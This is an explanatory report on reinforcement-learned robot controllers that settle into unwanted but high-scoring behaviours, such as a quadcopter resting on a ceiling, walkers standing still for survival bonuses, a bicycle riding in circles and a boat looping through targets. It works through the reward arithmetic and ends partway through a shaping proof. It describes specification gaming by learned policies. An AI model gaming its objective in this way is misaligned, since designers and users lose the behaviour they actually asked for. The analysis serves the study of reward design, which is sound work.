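# Unintended Stable Behaviours in Learning Robots

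## How a robot learns to control itself, and what a stable motion is

An unintended stable behaviour is a resting state or repeating motion that a learning robot settles into and that scores well in training, but that its designer did not want. These robots get their controllers through reinforcement learning, in which a program varies the controller by trial and error and keeps the changes that raise a numerical score. A quadcopter given points for staying airborne may climb to the ceiling, and a simulated bicycle given points for approaching a goal may ride in circles. Explaining these behaviours requires a little reinforcement learning and a little stability theory, the study of which motions a physical system stays in and which it drifts away from.

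Learned flight now works well enough on real aircraft for this to be a practical matter. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind trained racing drones entirely in simulation. They then flew the drones at up to 22 metres per second against a five-time Swiss champion, and the drones finished ahead of him in nearly every race. However, the drones relied on a hall with 42 motion-capture cameras and on a desktop computer on the ground that ran their controllers.

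### Learning to hover

Hovering at a fixed point is a much easier task than racing, and it shows all the parts. An early demonstration came from ETH Zurich, where Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to set the thrust of a drone's four rotors. At each step the network receives 18 numbers, the observations: three for the drone's position relative to the target point, three for its velocity, three for its rate of rotation and nine for its orientation. It puts out four numbers, one command per rotor. The learned rule that turns observations into motor commands is the policy. Here it is a small network with two layers of 64 units, plus a simple conventional controller that helps to keep the drone level. (On its own that second controller is no use for the task. The drone simply flies away.)

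The designer does not write the policy. The designer writes a formula that gives a number at each time step, the reward, and the training program looks for a policy that makes the sum of those numbers large. Hwangbo and colleagues wrote theirs as a cost, which is a reward with a minus sign:

cost = 0.004 × distance from target + 0.0002 × size of the command + 0.0003 × rate of rotation + 0.0005 × speed

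Distance has by far the largest weight because the group cared most about position. The formula specifies hovering only indirectly, as a state in which all four terms are small, and the designer has to trust that no other state scores as well.

Training adds up the rewards of a whole flight, usually with later ones counting for less. The total is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ the discount factor, a number just below 1. The hovering drone had γ = 0.99 and a simulated time step of 0.01 seconds. A reward one second away is therefore worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the same reward now, and a reward five seconds away is worth less than 1%. The discount factor looks like a technical detail, but it decides how much a crash in the near future weighs against a gain at once.

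Training repeats in rounds. The program starts simulated drones in random positions and orientations, often tumbling, and lets the current policy fly them. At some points it adds a random change to the commands and follows the resulting flight. It then compares the total penalty after the change with that of a simulated flight from the same point under the unchanged policy. The program shifts the policy towards the changed command if the total is lower, and away from it if the total is higher. One round used about a million time steps and took under ten seconds. After ten minutes the flight looked good.

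One trial of the task is called an episode, and a termination rule determines when it ends. For the racing drones of Geles and colleagues, an episode lasted 30 seconds but ended early if the drone hit a wall or a gate, and after most collisions with another drone. The robot earns no reward after an episode ends, so the termination rule defines the task as much as the reward formula does. The racing reward also included a shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. The drone earned points for every metre it moved closer to the next gate. An untrained policy would hardly ever finish a race by luck, so a reward only for finishing would give the program almost nothing to learn from.

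Almost all of this learning happens in simulation, because training on a physical robot would take too long and break it too often. The racing policy needed 200 million time steps at 50 steps a second, or about 46 days of continuous flight with many collisions. The simulator ran them in 27 hours on one graphics card. Running the finished policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and it can work even with a crude simulator. The one that Hwangbo and colleagues built ignored air drag, but when they threw the real drone into the air upside-down at about 5 metres per second, it righted itself more steadily than it had in simulation. They attributed the difference to drag and gyroscopic effects that the simulator left out, and that happened to help in this case.

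### Equilibria, limit cycles and their basins

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. It is a stable equilibrium because the marble rolls back if pushed a little. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also in equilibrium, but the slightest touch makes it roll off. Tedrake (2024) defines stability precisely in *Underactuated Robotics*, lecture notes for a course at MIT. An equilibrium is stable if, for any chosen distance from it, a system that starts close enough never strays beyond that distance. It is asymptotically stable if the system also eventually returns to the equilibrium. The set of starting states from which the system ends up at the equilibrium is called its basin of attraction. For the marble, the basin is everything inside the rim. The basins of two equilibria cannot overlap,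 since each starting state leads to only one place.

With a robot, the system in question is the robot and its policy together. A pendulum with a motor at its pivot makes this plain. If θ is its angle from hanging straight down, m its mass, l its length, b the friction, g gravity and u the motor's torque, then

m l² θ″ + b θ′ + m g l sin θ = u

With the motor off (u = 0), hanging down is stable and standing upright is unstable. If the controller applies u = 2 m g l sin θ, the gravity term changes sign and the pendulum moves as if gravity pointed upwards. Upright is now stable and hanging down is not, although the hardware is the same. Whether a drone is stable therefore depends on its policy, and training that alters the policy can also change where the stable states are.

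Many useful motions never come to rest. In a steady walk, the legs repeat the same cycle, and after a small stumble a good walker returns to it, though perhaps a fraction of a second ahead or behind of where it would have been. A repeating motion with this property is called a limit cycle. Limit cycles can also be unstable, in which case a robot would leave them at the first disturbance, but here the term always means the stable kind. A machine can have a limit cycle without a computer, as engineers have shown by building two-legged machines with no motor or controller that walk down a gentle ramp in a stable gait.

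The simplest model of such a machine is a wheel without a rim, which rolls down a slope on the ends of its spokes. Gravity adds speed during each step, and the impact of the next spoke takes some away. Tedrake shows that on a moderate slope a wheel that starts downhill either runs out of energy and stands still or settles into a steady roll, and that both outcomes are stable. For eight spokes one metre long and a slope of 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees), his formulas give a threshold of 0.76 radians per second at the start of a step. The wheel stops if it starts below that speed, but otherwise it converges on 1.5 radians per second, whether it began slower or faster than that, as each impact removes 29% of its speed and the slope restores it.

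A stable motion can still be easy to upset. In *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005) mapped the basin of attraction (the starting states that lead to the stable motion) for a model of two stiff legs that walk down a very slight slope. The model's gait is a stable limit cycle, but its basin fills only 0.3% of the area that any control of the swinging leg could achieve. From nearly all other starting states, the model falls over. When they added a spring that brings the swinging leg forward quickly and holds it there, the basin grew until falling forward was no longer a problem. A controller can thus widen a basin without changing the motion itself.

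### Why training favours stable behaviour

Training selects only for return. If each step of a behaviour brings some positive reward, a behaviour that keeps going accumulates more than one that soon ends in a fall. This is true whether or not the behaviour is the intended task.

A simulated walker might earn one point per step for not having fallen (a survival bonus), plus points for forward speed. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, standing still forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A headlong lunge that earns v extra points per step and ends in a fall after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5 × (1 + v), which beats standing only if v is above about 1.5. With a survival bonus of five points, v must be above about 7.7. With no bonus, any lunge beats standing, because the lunge earns something and standing earns nothing.

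Experimental results roughly match the sum. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and, for fairness, scores all the resulting policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly gave the best walking. Too small a bonus led to policies that fall forward, and too large a bonus led to policies that stand still. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) also got policies that stood still for a thousand time steps, using a much simpler training method than usual. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a simulated humanoid with a bonus of five points per step, and fixes it by subtracting the bonus during training. These papers use different search methods, so the effect is probably not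 specific to one algorithm, though some algorithms may be more prone to it than others.

Such a walker would score higher by walking steadily than by standing still, because a steady walk earns points for speed as well as the survival bonus. But most small changes to a policy that stands produce one that topples, which scores worse, so a search that moves by small changes tends to stay there. Standing is a local optimum, meaning that it scores better than all nearby policies but worse than some more distant one. An unwanted behaviour can also be the true maximum of the return, in which case a better search would only find it sooner.

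The argument holds only if the reward is positive on balance. If the robot loses points at every step, it loses fewer by ending early, so the quickest crash may score best unless the designer penalises crashes. Geles and colleagues deducted at least one point for any collision by their racing drones.

It also reaches only as far ahead as the discount factor allows. With their value of 0.985 at 50 steps a second, a loss five seconds ahead counts for about 2% of its size, so an instability that takes ten seconds to bring a drone down would barely reduce the return in training. The starting states also matter, because the return is averaged over many episodes. A program that starts its drones tumbling at random, as the one for the hovering drone did, should favour a rest state with a wide basin over one that the drone can reach only from close by. Such training will tend to produce behaviours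 that are hard to knock the robot out of, which is useful only if they are the right ones.

### What counts as an unintended stable mode

In this report, an "unintended stable mode" is a resting state or repeating motion that a trained policy settles into and that scores well but is not the behaviour the designer wanted.

A crash does not meet this definition because it earns little or no reward. A drone lying on the floor is in a very stable equilibrium, but further training will normally push the policy away from it, whereas further training of the same kind tends to preserve or refine an unintended stable mode. Such a mode is also not apparent from the learning curve, because the return rises and levels off much as it would if the robot were mastering the task.

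A small adjustment can improve a correct controller that is poorly tuned, but it cannot turn standing into walking. The hovering drone of Hwangbo and colleagues came to rest 1.3 centimetres from its target and tracked waypoints less exactly than conventional controllers do. Strictly speaking, its equilibrium was in the wrong place, but the drone was doing the task, and the group noted that a constant offset would remove most of the error.

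The hardest distinction to draw is between an unwanted behaviour and a surprising solution that the designer welcomes. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term in their title as satisfying the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. They compare this with AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished Go experts and proved pivotal in the program's second game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways to get a high score. Krakovna and colleagues place them at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

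The racing drones learned to block opponents and to hold back when overtaking was unsafe. Nobody had programmed either behaviour, and the designers present both as successes. Most unintended stable modes are cases of specification gaming, but the walker that stands still for its survival bonus is a doubtful case, because the stated objective also rewarded speed and the policy never earned that reward. It still counts as an unintended stable mode because the designer wanted the robot to walk, whereas the same policy would be a success in a robot meant to wait by a door.

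## The quadcopter at the ceiling, worked through

The quadcopter that climbs to the ceiling and falls is an illustration, and no primary report of such a training run seems to exist. A 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of about sixty cases, has no quadcopter, but it does include an evolved creature that was meant to stick to the ceiling and left the simulated room instead.

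The example on the list most similar to the quadcopter is a simulated robot that earned a small reward for every frame until its pancake hit the floor. It learned to throw the pancake as high as possible to delay the landing. Keeping the pancake in the pan would have earned more, but training got stuck on throwing. A quadcopter rewarded for staying airborne has a similar reward, and its physics is simple enough to work out by hand.

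### Returns for dropping, climbing and hovering

Suppose that the drone earns 1 point for every 0.01 seconds in the air and that the episode ends when it touches the floor. It starts at rest 1 metre up, under a ceiling at 3 metres, and its rotors can push with twice its weight. From rest, a body with constant acceleration a covers a distance h in a time

t = √(2h/a)

With the motors off, the drone accelerates downwards at g (9.81 m/s²) and hits the floor after 0.45 seconds. Full thrust is twice the drone's weight, which leaves a net upward force equal to its weight, so it accelerates upwards at g. It covers the 2 metres to the ceiling in 0.64 seconds and arrives at 6.3 metres per second. Suppose the ceiling stops it completely and its rotors then stop, either because the impact breaks them or because the policy cuts the power. The drone then falls 3 metres to the floor in 0.78 seconds, for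 a total of 1.42 seconds in the air.

An episode of n steps at 1 point each has a return of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

| Behaviour | Time in the air | Return with γ = 0.99 | Return with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at once | 0.45 s | 36 | 44 |
| Climb, hit the ceiling, fall | 1.42 s | 76 | 132 |
| Hover forever | no limit | 100 | 1,000 |

A flight of under a second and a half earns 76% of what endless hovering earns with γ = 0.99, but 13% with γ = 0.999. Only γ differs between the two columns; the drone and the task are the same. The shorter horizon makes the wrong behaviour nearly as good as the right one because it gives little weight to the flight time lost after the crash.

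Settings like these are in normal use. Hwangbo and colleagues used the same discount factor and time step for their hovering drone, but a different reward. With the settings of the Zurich racing drones, climbing and falling would earn 66% of the return for endless hovering. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) trains a simulated two-dimensional quadcopter at 0.05 seconds per step, with a discount factor of 0.9915 for one learning algorithm and 0.9705 for another. The same flight would earn about 22% with the first value and 57% with the second. A discount factor is therefore hard to interpret without its time step.

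### Why training can stop short of hovering

Climbing and falling still scores 24 points less than hovering, so training might not stop there. If the drone ran on a vertical rail, so that it could not tip over, gradient-based training, which follows the slope of the return in small steps, would eventually lead to hovering, because a gentler climb lasts longer and earns more. With thrust of 1.5 times its weight, the drone earns 82 points over the climb and fall, and with 1.1 times it earns 94.

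Near full thrust, however, the slope is shallow. Cutting the thrust from 2 to 1.9 times the weight adds only 0.8 points, which random variation between episodes can easily hide. Clipping can also remove the slope entirely. Genesis World's *Training a drone hover policy with RL*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, clips each of the policy's four outputs to the range from −1 to 1 before it sets the propeller speeds, and many other environments do something similar. If the network's output is far above the maximum, a slightly smaller output produces the same thrust and the same return, so the training program has no slope to follow.

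Off the rail, the drone must also stay level. A policy that has not learned to balance may gain little from lower thrust, because the drone tips over before it can stay in the air much longer. Training has to improve thrust and balance together to reach hovering, and the gain from doing so is only modest.

There is some evidence that learning to stay alive is a separate, early stage of training. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) trained three quadcopter policies for 6 million time steps each. The policy with the strictest termination rule spent roughly the first 700,000 steps learning to survive. Its return improved only after that, and it passed the final tests. Survival can thus be a passing stage, but whether training gets beyond it depends on what else is rewarded, and the example here rewards only survival.

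### A fall, a resting place and a cycle

The phrase "climbs to the ceiling and falls" could describe three motions, and they differ in stability.

In a single climb and fall, the drone passes through each state once and ends on the floor, so the motion is not stable in any sense that applies to motion. The policy may be stable, in that further training keeps leading back to it. The climb and fall does not meet the definition of an unintended stable mode, although its return of 76 is far better than that of an ordinary crash. Someone watching the training could mistake it for a cycle, because the simulator puts the drone back at 1 metre after each fall and the drone climbs again.

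Resting against the ceiling is an equilibrium, and a robust one. If the rotors keep turning after contact, the ceiling pushes back with a force equal to the excess thrust:

N = T − W

where N is the contact force, T the thrust and W the weight. At twice the weight in thrust, the drone presses on the ceiling as hard as it would press on a table with its motors off. Suppose that it touches the ceiling through a ring-shaped propeller guard of radius r. To tip it, a disturbance has to lift one side of the guard away from the ceiling while the drone pivots on the opposite edge. The contact resists this with a torque of up to

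τ = N × r = (T − W) × r

The Crazyflie 2.0, a very small research drone, has a mass of 0.028 kilograms and an arm length of about 0.033 metres, according to Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*. Its weight is therefore 0.27 newtons. If its guard is as wide as its arms and it pushes against the ceiling with thrust equal to twice its weight, the contact resists a torque of about 0.009 newton metres. That is large for such a small drone. Based on the moment of inertia in the same paper, a steady torque only a hundredth as large would turn the drone through a right angle in about 0.8 seconds in free flight if nothing corrected it.

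At the ceiling, the drone therefore stays level even before it has learned to balance. During training, the program adds random changes to the motor commands. These destabilise a drone that cannot yet balance in free flight, but contact with the ceiling keeps it level. The torque that resists tipping also grows with thrust, so the crudest policy, full power at all times, keeps the drone steadiest.

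The equilibrium has a wide basin of attraction in the vertical direction too. As long as the drone stays level, full thrust carries it back to the ceiling from any height. A blow would have to send it downwards at nearly 8 metres per second for it to hit the floor.

A drone resting on the ceiling earns a point at every step, so its return is the same as for hovering: 100 with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 with γ = 0.999. A longer horizon discourages climbing and falling but not resting on the ceiling. A better search wouldn't help either, since the policy already achieves the maximum return. A small reduction in thrust leaves the return unchanged, and a large one makes the drone leave the ceiling and probably crash. This case exactly fits the definition of an unintended stable mode.

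The remaining possibility is a repeated cycle in which the drone never reaches the floor. Suppose the policy cuts the motors on contact with the ceiling, restarts them at 2 metres on the way down, and leaves them on until the next contact. The drone falls freely for 1 metre, brakes over the next metre, stops 1 metre above the floor and climbs again. Each cycle takes 1.54 seconds. If the ceiling brings the drone to rest each time, every fall starts from the same height at zero speed, so the effect of an earlier disturbance disappears at the next contact. The rimless wheel keeps its steady roll in a similar way, by losing speed at each impact. The vertical motion is therefore a limit cycle, and it also earns the full return.

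But the drone is in free flight for nearly all of each cycle, so it has to balance just as a hovering drone does. A policy that can do this could hover instead. The reward doesn't prevent the cycle, but an untrained policy is far more likely to end up resting on the ceiling, which takes no skill.

### Airflow near a real ceiling

On real hardware, a nearby ceiling also pulls the quadcopter up towards it. *Ceiling Effects for Hybrid Aerial-Surface Locomotion of Small Rotorcraft* (Hsiao and Chirarattananon, 2019) explains why. A rotor normally draws its air from above. Close to a ceiling, that air has to come in sideways through the gap, and it moves faster as the gap narrows. Faster air has lower pressure, so the pressure above the rotor drops and the rotor moves up. *Empirical Study of Ceiling Proximity Effects and Electrostatic Adhesion* (2024) describes the same effect for both wings and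 rotors.

For an idealised single rotor of radius R at a distance D below the ceiling, Hsiao and Chirarattananon derive that the power needed for a given thrust falls by a factor of

k = ½ + ½ √(1 + (R/D)²/8)

At a distance of one radius, k is 1.03, a saving of about 3%. The saving is 27% at a quarter of a radius and 57% at a tenth, so the effect is very short-ranged. In a bench test, four propellers with a radius of 23 millimetres, arranged as on a quadcopter, needed only a third of their usual power close to the ceiling.

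The pull makes hovering just below a ceiling unstable. Suppose the throttle is set slightly too low to hover in open air. At one distance from the ceiling, the extra thrust makes up the difference and the drone is in equilibrium. If it rises a little, the thrust grows and it continues up to the ceiling, and if it sinks a little, the thrust shrinks and it falls. Near the floor, the corresponding effect helps stabilise the drone's height, because a drone that sinks gets more lift.

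van Dam and van Kampen (2020), in *Obstacle avoidance for quadrotors using reinforcement learning and obstacle-airflow interactions*, point out what this means for avoiding collisions. They trained a policy to detect the ground from its effect on the forces acting on a Parrot Bebop 1 drone, and it prevented a collision in 80% of test flights. They did not fly the drone under a ceiling but estimated the upward pull there, from other researchers' measurements, at 0.32 newtons per kilogram, or about 3% of the drone's weight. They expected a ceiling to be easier to detect than the ground. However, the drone might have to react sooner, because the force pulls it towards the obstacle.

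Engineers have also put drones on ceilings deliberately, and their results are the best available check on the resting case. Zou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Perch a quadrotor on planes by the ceiling effect*, built a 1.1-kilogram quadcopter that holds on to a flat surface using only thrust and its propeller guards. It used 340 watts when pressed against a ceiling, against 517 watts when hovering. In a fan-generated wind of 5 metres per second, its position error was 0.003 metres when perched, a twentieth of the 0.06 metres when hovering.

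This supports the calculation, but while the drone was perched, its flight controller kept commanding zero rotation, so the experiment does not show how steady the contact would be without active control. A learned policy that sends equal power to all four rotors would have only the contact to keep the drone steady.

The drone loses contact with the ceiling if the thrust falls too far. Zou and colleagues lowered the throttle in steps to find the limit, and the drone dropped away at 29%. They had to raise the throttle above 60% to bring it back, after which 34% was enough to hold it. The difference fits the airflow explanation, because a drone loses the extra lift when it leaves the ceiling and so needs more power to return than to stay.

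A weakening battery would have the same effect more slowly. The battery on that drone stores about 41 watt-hours at its nominal voltage, enough for roughly seven minutes at 340 watts. Training episodes last at most 15 seconds in the Genesis World tutorial and 5 seconds in *To Learn or Not to Learn*. The drone would fall long after any training episode had ended, and most simulators of this kind do not model battery drain anyway. A drone could therefore learn to rest against the ceiling in simulation and get a perfect score, but on real hardware it would stay there for some minutes and then drop. This is perhaps the most plausible way for the story to come true.

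A rotor strike would end the behaviour sooner. Zou and colleagues designed their guards to take the load of contact, but on a drone without guards the blades may hit the ceiling first. A simulator that treats the drone as one solid shape, or leaves out damage, would not penalise the strike.

### When the way an episode ends creates the same pull

Many simulated training rooms have no ceiling. The one in the Genesis World tutorial contains a ground plane, a drone and an optional target marker. The drone has nothing overhead to rest against, but the termination rule includes a height limit, which can also lead a drone to fly upwards.

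This example uses the same drone and rewards as before, with γ = 0.99, but replaces the ceiling with a height limit at 3 metres. The designer subtracts 100 points for hitting the floor and nothing for leaving through the top. Dropping at once now has a return of −27, while leaving through the top at full thrust takes 0.64 seconds and has a return of 47. A perfect hover would still earn 100, but a drone that is learning to hover stays up for a while, tips over and hits the floor. Such an attempt has to last 1.33 seconds before it scores better than leaving through the top.

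If the penalty were 100 points for either exit, leaving through the top would have a return of −5, and an attempt at hovering would need to last only 0.64 seconds to beat it. The unequal penalties roughly double the time a clumsy drone has to stay up before trying to hover scores better than leaving through the top. Meanwhile, training reinforces every change that makes the drone leave through the top more reliably.

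Negative rewards have a related effect, since a quick crash can score best under them. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots this for a simulated pendulum. When the pendulum accumulated costs, early termination created a local optimum in which it headed straight for the termination condition. The paper suggests either penalizing termination or adding a constant bonus for every step that does not end the episode, and argues that earlier work had not stressed the danger enough.

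The same plots show that termination can be useful. Combined with a bonus for staying alive, it removed a false optimum in which the pendulum hung downwards, because the episode ended before the pendulum could collect any reward there. Ending the episode when the quadcopter touches the ceiling would likewise stop it from collecting reward there, cutting the return for this behaviour from 100 to 47. That is still more than the 36 for dropping at once, so the designer would also need a penalty to keep early learning from favouring the ceiling. On a real drone, a separate safety controller can enforce a height limit whatever the policy does.

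Constant survival rewards remain common. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to walk from human motion, grants one at each step to discourage early termination and to keep the total reward positive. Whether such a bonus is dangerous depends on what surrounds it. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a hovering drone 4 points per step, subtracts 100 for leaving a boundary 0.6 metres from the target, and also subtracts 30 times the squared distance from the target. It has smaller penalties for speed, rotation and heading. A drone that hangs motionless and correctly aligned at a distance d therefore earns

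4 − 30d²

points per step. This is positive only within about 0.37 metres of the target. A drone pressed against a ceiling half a metre above the target would lose 3.5 points per step, so the distance term makes resting there a poor choice.

But the crash penalty is not large enough to make staying in bounds the better choice everywhere. With γ = 0.99, losing 3.5 points per step forever gives a return of −350, whereas leaving the bounds at once gives −100. A drone stuck more than about 0.41 metres from its target therefore does better by crashing. A drone that can fly back should do so, since a perfect hover has a return of 400. The problem arises only for a policy that has not yet learned to fly back, which includes every policy early in training.

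The Genesis World tutorial applies one fixed crash penalty if the drone drifts more than 3 metres sideways or 2 metres vertically from the target, descends below 0.1 metres, or tilts too far. Leaving upwards therefore carries the same penalty as hitting the ground. The two exits also take about the same time, so neither has a meaningful advantage, at least for a drone that starts at a target 1 metre above the ground. The policy can run the propellers at between 0.2 and 1.8 times hovering speed. Thrust grows with the square of that speed, so it ranges from 4% to 324% of the drone's weight. At full power the drone would cross the upper limit after about 0.43 seconds, and at minimum power it would reach the lower limit after about 0.44 seconds.

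The tilt condition has a threshold of 180 degrees, which a roll or pitch angle measured in the usual way never exceeds, so a drone can turn upside down without ending the episode.

The tutorial's reward has no explicit survival bonus, but it may contain a hidden one. The main term rewards the drone for getting closer to its target, so a drone that stays still elsewhere gets nothing from it. Another term rewards the drone at every step for keeping its heading near zero, wherever it is. A drone that hovered a metre above its target with the right heading would collect that reward until the episode timed out. Whether this could ever score as well as flying to the target depends on the weight the designer gives to heading.

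## Rewards for progress that pay for going in circles

The quadcopter at the ceiling earns points for staying up, wherever it is. A designer who wants a robot to go somewhere more often rewards movement towards the target, so that a robot resting in the wrong place earns nothing. But the robot may then earn points by approaching the target again and again without arriving.

Designers reward progress because, as with the racing drones, a reward for arrival alone provides almost no feedback for training. Du encountered this problem with a simulated drone in *Learning Obstacle-Avoiding Drone Navigation with PPO and SAC*, a student project at Stanford. Two standard learning algorithms performed poorly until Du added shaping rewards and a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. Even then, the drone did not fully solve the task.

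Course slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology, with a dog that learns to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then only for going in and picking up the slippers, and finally only for bringing them back. The trainer stops rewarding the trip to the closet once the dog has mastered it. A robot's reward formula normally stays the same throughout training, so the robot can keep collecting the reward for an early step forever.

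### The bicycle of Randløv and Alstrøm

The best-known case is a simulated bicycle from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a policy that could balance the bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), which estimates the return of each action in each state and corrects recent estimates after every step. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), and one network handled balance while another handled steering.

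The shaping function rewarded the bicycle for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles. *Specification Gaming Examples* says it circled the goal and describes the loop as physically stable. Another common account says it circled the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The two versions suggest different reasons for the circling, and geometry helps to choose between them.

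### What a lap is worth

Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre by which it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for each metre of retreat. It rides at speed v around a circle of radius R, and the goal is somewhere outside the circle. The farthest point of the circle is 2R farther from the goal than the nearest point. The bicycle covers that difference once per lap on the way in, for 2R points, and once on the way out, for nothing. A lap is 2πR long and takes 2πR/v, so the average rate of reward is

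2R ÷ (2πR/v) = v/π

or about 32% of what the bicycle earns by riding straight at the goal. The radius cancels out, so large and small circles pay equally well.

The direct ride earns more points per second but stops earning them on arrival. A ride of length D earns D points in total. Circling earns the same total after a time πD/v and then continues to earn. At 3 metres per second, a bicycle 1,000 metres from its goal could arrive in about five and a half minutes. Circling would take about seventeen and a half minutes to earn the same number of points.

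The bicycle earns less reward per lap when its circle encloses the goal. If the centre of the circle is a distance d from the goal, and d is smaller than R, the bicycle's distance from the goal varies between R − d and R + d, so each lap earns a reward of 2d. A circle centred on the goal earns nothing, because the bicycle never gets closer.

| Path | Average reward, as a share of riding straight at the goal |
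|---|---|
| Circle centred on the goal | 0% |
| Circle enclosing the goal, off centre by half its radius | 16% |
| Circle with the goal outside it | 32% |
| Long, thin oval pointing at the goal | up to 50% |

No closed path can earn more than 50%, since the bicycle has to retreat as far as it approaches.

These figures leave out discounting, which changes the result considerably. Let τ be the time over which the discount factor cuts the weight of a reward to 37%. If τ is much longer than a lap, circling forever has a return of about vτ/π, and the direct ride has a return of

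vτ × (1 − e^(−D/vτ))

Circling is the better choice only if the direct ride would take less than about 0.38τ. For the ride of 1,000 metres at 3 metres per second, τ would have to be over 14 minutes, which means a discount factor of about 0.99999 with a time step of 0.01 seconds. For the hovering drone of Hwangbo and colleagues, τ was only about one second, and with that value the direct ride is much better.

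*Reward Shaping* (FF, 2021), a set of personal notes, gives the usual explanation that this reward makes riding in circles better for the bicycle than going to the goal. This is true only if the policy is optimised over a long enough horizon. A longer horizon makes the bicycle's loop more attractive, although it made the quadcopter's climb and fall less attractive.

Even a policy with a very long horizon would do better to ride most of the way to the goal first, collecting reward at the full rate, than to circle at the start. So if the circles did run around the starting point, the bicycle was getting about a third of the available reward and was probably not maximising its return. More likely, it had learned to balance but not yet to steer, and it received a modest reward for continuing to ride. The version in which it circled the goal fits a far-sighted policy a little better, although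 such a policy should keep the goal outside the loop.

### Why a bicycle circles so easily

Balance is a separate reason for circling. A bicycle in a steady turn has to lean inwards at an angle φ given by

tan φ = v²/(gR)

At 3 metres per second, riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres needs a lean of about 1 degree, and a radius of 20 metres needs about 2.6 degrees. A policy that keeps the bicycle upright but has a constant error of a degree or two in its lean will therefore steer it in circles of roughly the size in the second account. Learning to balance does not correct this error, because a slight, steady lean does not make the bicycle fall.

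Balancing does not favour any direction either. The ground is flat and looks the same whichever way the bicycle points, so a push that turns it by ten degrees leaves it just as well balanced. To ride straight, a policy has to keep sensing and correcting its heading. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complained that one reinforcement learning approach (almost certainly the Copenhagen one) had needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

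Whether such a circle is a limit cycle depends on the policy's inputs. If the policy reacts only to lean and steering, a bump will shift the bicycle onto a new circle of the same size with a different centre, even though the lean and steering angle return to their old values. The reward is the same on the new circle as long as the goal is still outside it, so training does not favour holding the circle in place. The circling is still stable, so it counts as an unintended stable mode even when the path is not a limit cycle.

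The slides from Brown University give another explanation of the circles. There the designer adds a reward for balancing, and the bicycle goes in circles because turning towards the goal might make it fall. This is a survival reward, like the quadcopter's. If balancing earns b points per step and arrival earns G points and ends the episode, then arriving has the higher return only if

G > b/(1 − γ)

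With γ = 0.99, the reward for reaching the goal must exceed the reward for 100 steps of balancing. This condition does not depend on the distance to the goal, so moving the goal closer would not help. The slides suggest adjusting the sizes of the two rewards but note that this is tricky in practice. Rewarding approach without penalising retreat is the better-documented cause of the Copenhagen circles, but both problems could easily affect the same bicycle.

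### Loops without distance

A robot can also collect reward by repeating a loop when the reward doesn't depend on distance. In one case in *Specification Gaming Examples*, designers gave a soccer robot a shaping reward for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible.

The arithmetic is similar to the bicycle's. Suppose a touch is worth 1 point and a goal 100. A robot that makes and breaks contact with the ball five times a second earns as many points as a goal every 20 seconds, without having to dribble, aim or deal with an opponent. Kicking the ball towards the goal sends it away and interrupts the touch rewards. Making contact corresponds to the bicycle's approach and breaking it to the retreat, and again the designer rewards the first without penalising the second.

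The same list includes a boat-racing game in which the learned policy drove in a circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The targets were supposed to mark progress along the course, but the policy also received reward for repeat hits, which marked no further progress.

### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

An obvious fix is to subtract points for moving away from the goal at the same rate as the designer adds them for moving toward it. The bicycle then gains 2R points on one half of the lap and loses 2R on the other. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this fix into a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that do not meet the theorem's condition.

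The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. Whenever the robot moves from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds to the ordinary reward the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. According to the theorem, any policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and vice versa.

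The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂), and those cancel too. After n steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

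γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

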